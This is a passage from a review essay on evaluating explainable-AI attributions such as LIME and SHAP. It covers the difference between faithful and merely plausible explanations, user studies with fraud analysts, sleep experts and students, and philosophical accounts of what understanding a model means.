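The workers could find faults in the model because the explanations were accurate enough to show them. An odd explanation is harder to interpret when we don't know whether it is accurate. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, illustrates this with a network that classifies a picture as a bird. The model may be sound or faulty, and the explanation may be faithful or not, which gives four combinations.

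| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model, which uses the bird** | Highlights the bird | May highlight anything, including the bird |
| **Faulty model, which uses the background** | Highlights the background | May highlight anything, including the bird |

If the heatmap highlights the background, the model may be faulty or the explanation may be wrong. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell which, and might reject a good model. A heatmap that highlights the bird is more reassuring, but it could be unfaithful and hide a fault in the model.

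Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of models are sound and that, independently, 80% of explanations are faithful. Suppose also that faithful explanations look right if the model is sound and wrong if it is faulty, while unfaithful ones look right half the time. An explanation that looks right then has an 86% chance of being faithful, slightly better than the 80% for all explanations. Of the explanations that look wrong, 69% come from faulty models, so they are worth investigating, but the other 31% are false alarms about sound models.

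The result changes if faulty models are common. If only 30% of models are sound, an explanation that looks right has a 71% chance of being faithful, which is below the average for all explanations. The chance is also below average, at 76%, if 80% of models are sound again but unfaithful explanations always look right. In this example, looking right makes an explanation more likely to be faithful only if the share of models that are sound is larger than the share of unfaithful explanations that look right.

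Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility can't measure faithfulness. Plausibility depends on how well an explanation matches human knowledge, and faithfulness on how well it matches the model, so for any given explanation, neither affects the other. That is true, but across many explanations the two can still be correlated if most models use the features that people expect.

Someone with access to the model can check the heatmap more directly by replacing the background it highlights. If the answer then changes from "bird" to something else, the highlighting was correct.

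### Huskies and wolves

The best-known example of an implausible explanation exposing a faulty model also comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

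Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

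| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Some students may also have guessed that the researchers were hinting at a fault. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations probably caused much of it.

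But the conditions were very favourable. The classifier relied on a single clue that anyone could see, and nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing an explanation. The students had also studied machine learning, so they knew that classifiers can pick up such shortcuts.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer who inspects a new model usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, like the snow behind the wolves. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background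 to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

For the hand X-rays, they compared heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that marked only the hospital tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound networks, which did not use it. A developer who suspected the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that a sound network used it, as in the watermark study described earlier. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

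A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, three of the methods produced heatmaps for faulty and sound networks with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, while Guided Backpropagation's had a similarity of 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal. The lower figures are weak support for this, since the heatmaps did differ. But a developer wouldn't know from a difference to look for a hospital tag, and normally has no sound network to compare with the faulty one.

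They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw either only the predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output. The table shows the median ratings.

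| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they were given a warning. The median ratings suggest that heatmaps also helped a little. People who saw heatmaps without a warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 instead of 4, and they didn't rate the sound model lower. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone that unsure might still release the model. TCAV's success depended on somebody having thought of the right concept to test.

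These results fit the husky experiment. A faithful explanation of a faulty model looks wrong only if people can see what it points to and know that it shouldn't matter. Snow meets both conditions, but a blurred background may meet neither. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave traces all over an image, so there might be no single object for a heatmap to highlight.

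*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models with and without the signal. This comparison can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but not that a person with only the faulty model would notice it.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

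Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to any use of human judgement in testing faithfulness, because people can't tell whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand. If people did understand the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. She would believe she knew why the model made the prediction, and her decision would have legal consequences.

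They list Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper among those that confuse plausibility with faithfulness. That criticism is partly unfair, because people can judge whether an explanation is faithful when the model is as simple as the ones in Lundberg and Lee's surveys, though not when it is a black box.

Jin and colleagues are more concerned about wrong predictions. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 cases wrong. If its explanations look convincing half the time, about 5 of those mistakes will come with a convincing explanation. With a method whose explanations look convincing 90% of the time, the number rises to about 9, although the model makes no more mistakes than before.

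In a comparison of 16 explanation methods on networks that graded brain tumours from MRI scans, the methods with the most plausible heatmaps also tended to produce the most misleading explanations. The methods differed in how faithful they were, which may have affected the result. But choosing a more faithful method wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A network can base its grade on the tumour and still get the grade wrong, and a heatmap that highlights the tumour would then be faithful and plausible but misleading.

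Jin and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 tumours. The surgeons gave their own opinion, saw the AI's grade with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer. But agreeing with the AI could also make the heatmap seem more plausible, because a surgeon who had already reached the same grade had probably looked at the same part of the scan.

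If plausible explanations increase acceptance, they help only when they look more plausible for right predictions than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor is right in 70%, whether or not the model is right. If she accepts 90% of the model's answers, right or wrong, and decides the other cases herself, together they get 79% right, which is worse than the model alone. If she accepts 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, they get 86%. Jin and colleagues prove that the pair can never beat the better of the two if plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. The proof assumes that the doctor either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it, and real doctors may do something in between.

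They therefore recommend that developers make plausibility track the quality of the predictions rather than treat it as a goal. But a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows that plausibility could track quality without the explanations revealing anything about how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and make better decisions, although every explanation they saw was false. Jin and colleagues rule this out by requiring explanations to be faithful as well. If the only aim is to warn users about likely mistakes, an estimate of the chance of error would be enough, and it would make no false claims about the model's reasons.

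### Training explanations to win approval

Asking people to rate explanations is slow and expensive, so some researchers have started to predict the ratings. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues asked 24 people to rate explanations of image classifiers. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would have explained the predicted class. They then trained a network to predict the answers and named its output the PASTA score. The prediction is rough, since on that question the best version of the score correlated at 0.50 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for a typical individual rater.

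The risk is that a method could learn to please people at the expense of describing the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues demonstrate this with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and favours the masks that leave the classifier most confident. They replaced the classifier's score with a mixture:

weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary RISE, and setting it to 1 makes only predicted approval count. The table shows results for one photograph, which the classifier labelled "home or hotel".

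| λ | Predicted approval | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.0983 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.0874 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.0326 |

Predicted approval rose by only 0.19 points, while faithfulness fell by two thirds. Kazmierczak and colleagues say the heatmap began to "hallucinate" areas of interest and leave out others. The trade-off was milder for an image labelled "Renaissance", where approval rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed.

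They respond by combining the score with a measure of faithfulness, and warn that a method guided only by predicted approval may not give useful explanations. In another test, however, they used the score alone, applying 13 methods to each image and keeping the explanation with the highest PASTA score. These explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all methods, and they conclude that people can have more appealing explanations without losing faithfulness. But the measure is a correlation, with a perfect score of 1, and both averages are so close to zero that there was little faithfulness to lose. Picking the most appealing of 13 explanations also makes it likely that the chosen one will look right even if it is unfaithful, so users can infer less from its appearance than they could without this selection.

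*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates SHAP scores for parts of a language model's prompt and lets users regroup the words until they are satisfied with the explanation. In the paper's example, the model declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences didn't show whether the model had used the fact that this was the only dish, so the user split the sentences into phrases. That fact then received a high score.

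Someone who keeps regrouping words until she sees what she expected may only be confirming her own theory. To guard against this, the tool also measures faithfulness with a deletion test. In the restaurant example, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the regrouping. Four experts later compared explanations that people had made using the tool with explanations from two automatic methods, and chose the human-made ones as most helpful 64% of the time. This shows that the experts found those explanations more appealing, but the deletion test is better evidence that an explanation describes the model.

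### Explanations in fluent prose

Written explanations can be especially convincing because they read like a person giving reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate program learns to write explanations from human examples. The program is trained to produce text that resembles a human explanation, so nothing guarantees that the text describes the model.

A language model that turns SHAP scores into prose has better material, but it could still add claims the scores don't support. Suppose it receives the refused applicant's scores, −18 for late payments and −7 for income. It might write that her late payments suggest she is struggling with her debts, and that her income is too low for a loan of this size. Both statements sound sensible, but the scorecard doesn't measure whether she is struggling, and it ignores the size of the loan. She might apply for a smaller loan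 and be surprised to get the same score. Checking each sentence against the scores would catch these additions, but not errors in the scores themselves.

When the black box is a language model, people can ask it for its reasons. Boyle and colleagues warn that its answers can mislead because they often don't match how the model reached its output. In their example, a model reads a customer's remark about raw meat and doesn't recommend the restaurant. If asked why, it would probably mention the raw meat. That is a good reason not to go there, but the model could have produced it afterwards from the same text, whatever had led to its original answer. A better test is to delete the remark and ask for a recommendation again. Because a language model's answers can vary, Boyle and colleagues' tool asks ten times for each altered text and counts how often the answer changes.

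## Do attributions help people understand and use a model?

A person may find an explanation convincing and still be unable to use it. Researchers have looked at whether explanations help people predict what a model will do in a new case, make better decisions with it, learn when to follow or overrule it, or feel better informed. An explanation can provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, a loan officer could learn to predict which applicants the bank's model will refuse without getting any better at judging who would repay.

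### Predicting a classifier from heatmaps

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate a heatmap has to be before people can use it to predict a model's classifications. Each of the 200 participants saw a series of jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, A and B. The curves were mostly random, but each had either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one mattered. A heatmap over the curve marked the stretch that the AI had used. To tell the class, participants still had to look at the curve there and work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

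Participants guessed the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each guess. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. Testing people's understanding of a model by having them predict its output is called forward simulation. Random guessing would get half of the answers right.

Baer and colleagues split the participants into four groups and varied how well the heatmaps lined up with the stretch the AI had used. They lined up fully in one group, while in the others they covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch and also highlighted random points next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

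| Correctness of heatmaps | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a further drop of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But people with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The position of any threshold is also unclear, because the difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% heatmaps could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7).

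The 70% heatmaps were almost useless, which is surprising because they still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered. They may have helped so little because a shifted heatmap covers more of one side of a peak than the other, so the marked stretch can look like a slope. The heatmaps shifted left or right at random, so curves of the same class would sometimes have seemed to rise and sometimes to fall.

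The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many others stayed close to guessing. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 75% right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who made good predictions didn't always describe the model correctly. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 people named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. The heatmap itself was another difficulty. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and said nothing about the curve underneath.

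Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the AI, so they could set exactly how correct the heatmaps were, but this also limits how far the results generalize. The AI used one simple rule and was always right. Real attributions can be wrong in ways other than being shifted sideways, and nobody knows where SHAP or LIME would fall on the study's correctness scale, because different measures of correctness give different values. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

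### Earlier prediction tests

Experiments with real models had already given discouraging results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.

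Hase and Bansal took precautions that earlier studies had skipped. They explained some cases to students and tested them on others, because an explanation such as LIME's can reveal the model's output. They also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by guessing the true answer. In a second test, students saw a case with its prediction and explanation, then predicted the model's output for an altered version.

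LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points when the two tests were combined, with a margin of error of about 9. None of the five methods made a significant difference on forward simulation alone. The other significant gain was 9.5 points on altered cases, from a method that compares each case with a similar known one. These were the only two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and at Hase and Bansal's significance level, about one would be expected by chance alone.

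The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. But the students saw the examples a second time when they got the explanations, and no group saw them again without explanations. Some of the gains may have come from practice, which makes the small gains from most methods more discouraging.

Colin and colleagues (2022) tested whether more correct heatmaps make image classifiers easier to predict. According to Baer and colleagues, the study found no clear link between a method's correctness scores and how accurately people predicted the classifier, and on some datasets people did worse with the more correct methods. This is compatible with the experiment with the curves, because real methods differ in clutter as well as correctness, and a correct but complicated heatmap may be less useful than a simpler one. People can also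 recognise what is in a photograph without a heatmap, while the participants who saw the curves had only the heatmaps to go on.

### Making better decisions

A fraud analyst needs to know whether a transaction is fraudulent. She has little need to predict the model's score, because it is on her screen. Attributions show her which variables raised the score. This helps only if she can recognise when those variables are bad reasons to suspect fraud.

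Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a test of attributions at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Professional analysts reviewed past online purchases, and the researchers already knew which were fraudulent. Showing the analysts attributions from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter did not improve their decisions compared with showing them only the model's score.

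Chen and Talwalkar's group also developed a check that needs no analysts. They train a second model to detect fraud from the information an analyst would see, including the explanation. This check also gave negative results at Feedzai, which suggests that the explanations contained little extra information about fraud. The analysts therefore probably weren't just overlooking something useful.

Feedzai's researchers and university colleagues returned to the question in a larger controlled experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, lending, income and health risks in pregnancy. Participants always saw the model's score. In most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values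 and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers compared eight value functions while keeping everything else on the screen the same.

None of the eight reliably changed how often people made the right decision, but the estimates are rough. With the widely used marginal values, the odds of a correct decision were 24% lower than with no explanation, though given the standard error, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 47% to a rise of about 9%. The experiment gives no sign that SHAP scores help, but it can't rule out a small benefit or a large harm.

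The study also compared how explanations scored on automated tests, such as the deletion test, with how people reacted to them. People didn't rate the explanations that scored well as clearer, and were no more confident with them. They were less confident with explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features, although researchers often assume that short lists are easier to use.

In a different task, people made significantly worse choices with highlights from popular explanation methods than with no highlights. Chen and Talwalkar's group asked participants to choose the article that matched a short summary. This was a simplified version of matching reviewers to papers submitted to a conference, where organisers use models to suggest reviewers and a person then picks the best match. In one example, SHAP didn't visibly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail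 that set the right article apart from the others, so someone who concentrated on the highlighted words could easily have missed it. The participants weren't conference organisers, so the result may not carry over to real peer review.

### Sleep experts and two answer keys

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied experts doing their usual work. Eight professionals looked for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. In some sessions they saw only a neural network's suggestions of where arousals began. In others they also saw its confidence, its decision threshold, and DeepLIFT attributions for the signals it had used. They either had the network's help from the start or used it to check a recording they had already marked by hand.

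Whether the AI helped depends on which answers count as correct. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if someone finds most of the true arousals and marks few false ones. Scored against labels from the hospital that made the recordings, the experts averaged 0.42 alone and 0.56 with the AI. But the network had learned from those labels, so experts who followed its suggestions would move closer to them even where the labels were wrong. Scored against a consensus of the experts' own unaided markings and the hospital's labels, the experts averaged 0.57 with or without the AI.

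The choice of measure also matters in fraud detection. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the earlier study at Feedzai. Amarasinghe's team showed that conclusions about explanations can change completely if the measure reflects the company's goals and the fact that analysts can pass a difficult case to a senior colleague.

Kraft and colleagues' main finding in favour of explanations is that they improved performance by about 30% when experts used the AI to check their own work. This figure is based on the hospital's labels and compares the experts' scores with the AI's own score on the same recording. With explanations, the experts scored 0.59 and the AI 0.66, so the experts reached 90% of the AI's score. Without explanations, the experts scored 0.52 and the AI 0.75, so they reached 69%. The experts' own scores were therefore only about 13% higher with explanations,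 and the rest of the 30% arises because the AI scored lower on the recording with explanations.

Each condition used a different recording, so even the 13% may be partly due to one recording being easier to mark. When the experts had help from the start, they scored slightly lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58). The attributions also came with the confidence scores, so we can't tell which made any difference.

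The explanations also took time. The median checking session lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When experts had help from the start, the median session lasted 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. Kraft and colleagues had told the experts to engage with the explanations, and they noticed that people sped up with practice, so explanations might add less time in everyday use.

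### Knowing when to follow the model

If a model is sometimes wrong, people who work with it need to accept its good advice and reject the rest. The sleep experts mostly couldn't tell good advice from bad. They rarely deleted anything when they checked their work against the AI's suggestions, with or without explanations. On average, they ended up marking about 13 more arousals that the consensus confirmed and about 34 more that it didn't.

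One expert said that the AI had marked arousals "95% correctly", although only 35% of its suggestions matched the consensus and 62% matched the hospital's labels. With the AI's help, this expert found 75 of the 76 arousals in the consensus, but the number of arousals the expert marked falsely rose from 156 to 236.

Other studies have found that explanations can lead people to rely on a model too much. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), which found that showing people how a simple model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. The problem is therefore not limited to attributions for black boxes. Kraft and colleagues also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people often accepted even wrong suggestions from an AI unless the software made them think first.

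Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, because some of their explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. This is concerning, but it doesn't show that people relied more on the model, since someone can feel surer of a decision she would have made anyway. To show automation bias, the researchers would have to show that people accepted more of the model's wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

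Baer and colleagues mention several studies in which explanations made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers and decide better, and others in which people relied more on the AI whether it was right or not. According to Kraft and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations help only when the AI does better than people working alone. Explanations that merely made people agree with the AI more often would produce the same pattern, because agreeing more with a more accurate AI raises people's average accuracy. So a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people have learned when to trust the model.

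### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that we understand something in much more detail than we do. A list of attributions could easily create this illusion because it is short and easy to read, and a reader may mistake understanding the list for understanding the model.

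Some of Baer and colleagues' results fit this idea. Among people with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people with 70% heatmaps and 37% of those with 55% heatmaps, although these two groups did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were fully correct, people who felt that they understood also tended to predict somewhat better. This link mostly disappeared in the other groups, so the ratings were least informative where people were most likely to have misunderstood.

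However, these figures don't prove that the heatmaps caused the illusion. The experiment had no group that got feedback without heatmaps, and some people might have claimed to understand the AI after 20 rounds of feedback alone. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did include reviews without explanations, and explanations based on three of their eight value functions clearly raised people's confidence in their decisions. With conditional values, for instance, the odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 58%. They write in their summary that explanations raised confidence "consistently", but with marginal values the odds rose by only 11%, well within the margin of error. Confidence in a decision is also not quite the same as a feeling of understanding the model.

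In the article-matching task, most people who saw highlights from explanation methods thought the highlights had helped them, but their choices were worse. Hase and Bansal likewise found that students' ratings of explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help them.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this. The sleep experts rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual work at 8.4. One expert said work went much faster with the explanations, but took about twice as long with them in the checking sessions. Data scientists can also be too confident. Those mentioned earlier, from a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, misread SHAP's output but still relied on it.

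All eight sleep experts said they fully understood the explanations. Yet breathing and pulse ranked highest in the chart of the AI's most important signals, while clinical guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The network may really have relied on breathing and pulse, but Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the reference for DeepLIFT and acknowledge that this may have distorted the attributions for some signals. The experts could therefore understand the whole chart without knowing whether it correctly showed what the network relied on.

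### Where explanations have helped

Attributions help most clearly when people can see what an attribution points to and already know whether it should matter, as in the earlier experiments with wolf photographs and religious posts. LIME's gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment also fits this pattern. It appeared with personal records but not with film reviews, where a word's effect may depend on the rest of the sentence.

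In medicine, the results seem to depend on the format of the explanation and on who receives it. Kraft and colleagues cite Prinster and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with ones that compared it with typical cases. This comparison doesn't show whether either format is better than no explanation. Kraft and colleagues also cite Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced ones.

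Programmers who use language models have also reported benefits. Vitale and colleagues showed 37 professionals Shapley scores for whole parts of a prompt, such as a single requirement for the code. The participants said the scores made them more confident and helped them decide what to do with the model's output. These are opinions rather than measured decisions, but if a requirement gets a score near zero, a programmer can usefully check whether the code ignores it.

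Chen and Talwalkar conclude that researchers should design help for a particular task instead of relying on general-purpose explanations. For the matching task, their group highlighted the most similar phrases and sentences in the two texts. People made better choices with these highlights than with SHAP's or with none, even though the highlights explained nothing about the model.

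## What counts as understanding a model, and are readable models the better route?

The article-matching experiment shows that doing a task well is different from understanding the model behind it. It is less clear what understanding the model would involve. Páez warned in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that without an answer, people who design explanations have no well-defined goal. Understanding might consist of true beliefs about how the model works, abilities such as predicting and correcting it, or a grasp of a simplification that is useful but not strictly true.

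We can apply all of these to the SHAP output for the patient with a fever and a cough. Suppose a nurse sees the sickness score of 2 and the attribution of +1 for each symptom, but not the model's rules.

### True beliefs about how the model works

If understanding means having true beliefs, a complete description of the model should be ideal. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defended something close to this in 2021. They argued that a list of every weight in a neural network, along with the input values and the rule for picking the output, explains a classification because the classification follows logically from it. A longer list is harder to follow, but in their view it is still an explanation.

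Páez objects that even someone who could see all the weights couldn't connect them with the inputs. Each input passes through many layers, and the effect of changing it depends on all the other inputs. This seems right, and it resembles the Court of Justice's reason for saying that a complex formula wouldn't be enough for CK. Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights, because many different sets of weights would predict about equally well. He is mistaken about finished models, because the developer can read their weights from a file even if the training data doesn't determine a unique set.

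Someone can also hold a few true beliefs about a subject without understanding it. In an example that Páez takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has never heard of the greenhouse effect. She can answer the exam question without understanding the answer. Similarly, the nurse knows that the fever contributes 1 point on average over the two orders, but she doesn't know that the two symptoms interact.

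### Being able to predict and correct it

Páez would rather judge understanding by a person's success in using the system. He builds on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who say that people understand something if they can tell what would have happened had things been different. Being able to repair or even game a system also counts. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines understanding through abilities. An advantage is that we can test people, as forward simulation experiments do, instead of guessing what is in their heads.

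The nurse would do badly on such a test. If she were asked what the score would be without the cough, she would probably subtract 1 from 2 and answer 1. The correct answer is 5, the model's score for a fever alone.

Páez notes that the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2018 against the idea that understanding is a skill. One difficulty is that people can succeed at a task without understanding. Nearly half of the people who predicted the curves best couldn't name the pattern the AI used. Páez also accepts that the standard for success depends on the context, so "she understands the model" may mean little until we say which ability we mean. For example, a loan officer who can spot doubtful refusals may not know how to fix the model.

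Páez doesn't think understanding requires strictly true beliefs, partly because we can't verify many claims about what would have happened under different conditions. That is a reasonable worry about the climate, where we can't rerun the last century. It is a much weaker reason to accept false beliefs about a predictive model, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run the model again.

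He favours a surrogate model, a small decision tree or list of rules that imitates the whole black box. A user can follow the tree's other branches to see what would have happened in other cases. By contrast, he thinks attributions for single predictions show only which features mattered, not why. But the evidence he cites is mixed. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations, which is close to the ability he treats as central.

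### Simplifications that aren't strictly true

Scientists often understand things through models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher argued in 2022 that attribution methods work in the same way, because they simplify the black box, show which features make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many. If Fleisher is right, it's no objection to LIME that its linear model works nothing like a neural network.

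Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem but, following the philosopher Michael Strevens, she holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions between particles hardly matter. Her contrasting example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute that built it later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan concludes that both the leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail her test.

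The nurse's SHAP output fails it too. The two attributions describe a model in which each symptom is worth 1 point, which leaves out the interaction that makes the score 2 and not 10. If the score for both symptoms were 9.8, SHAP would give 4.9 to each, and using these numbers to predict the score for a single symptom would give an error of only 0.1. Attributions are therefore a bit like the gas law, which is also a good simplification when interactions are weak. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, but SHAP charts usually include no warning about when attributions do. A developer could add one by reporting how far the sums of attributions are from the model's real outputs when some features are missing.

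Some philosophers doubt that the false part of an idealisation contributes any understanding. They say it is merely convenient, and that we learn from what is true, such as the fact that particle interactions hardly matter at low pressure. If they are right, Fleisher's defence works only where a user knows what the attributions leave out and that it doesn't matter, and the nurse knows neither.

The attributions of −18 and −7 for the refused applicant's scorecard do well on every account of understanding. They are true, they distort nothing because the scorecard has no interactions, and anyone who knows the values behind them can work out what a change would do. So whether a SHAP chart gives understanding depends on the model as well as the chart, and someone who sees only the chart can't tell what kind of model it explains.

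### Understanding the model and understanding the world

The nurse could memorize the whole sickness score and still know nothing about illness. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge separates the proximate aim of an explanation, which is to explain something about the model, from the ultimate aim, which is the reason someone wants the explanation. For a scientist, the ultimate aim is often to learn about the world.

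Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is weak evidence that what the model has picked up is connected with the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. If other research supports the connection, scientists can learn from a model that nobody can read, but without that support even a perfectly readable model may teach them little. For example, anyone can see that a bank's scorecard subtracts 12 points for a late payment, but this doesn't show whether late payments lead to default or whether illness causes both.

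Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would leave open whether the model reaches its answers in the way that the world produces its outcomes. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither can settle that question.

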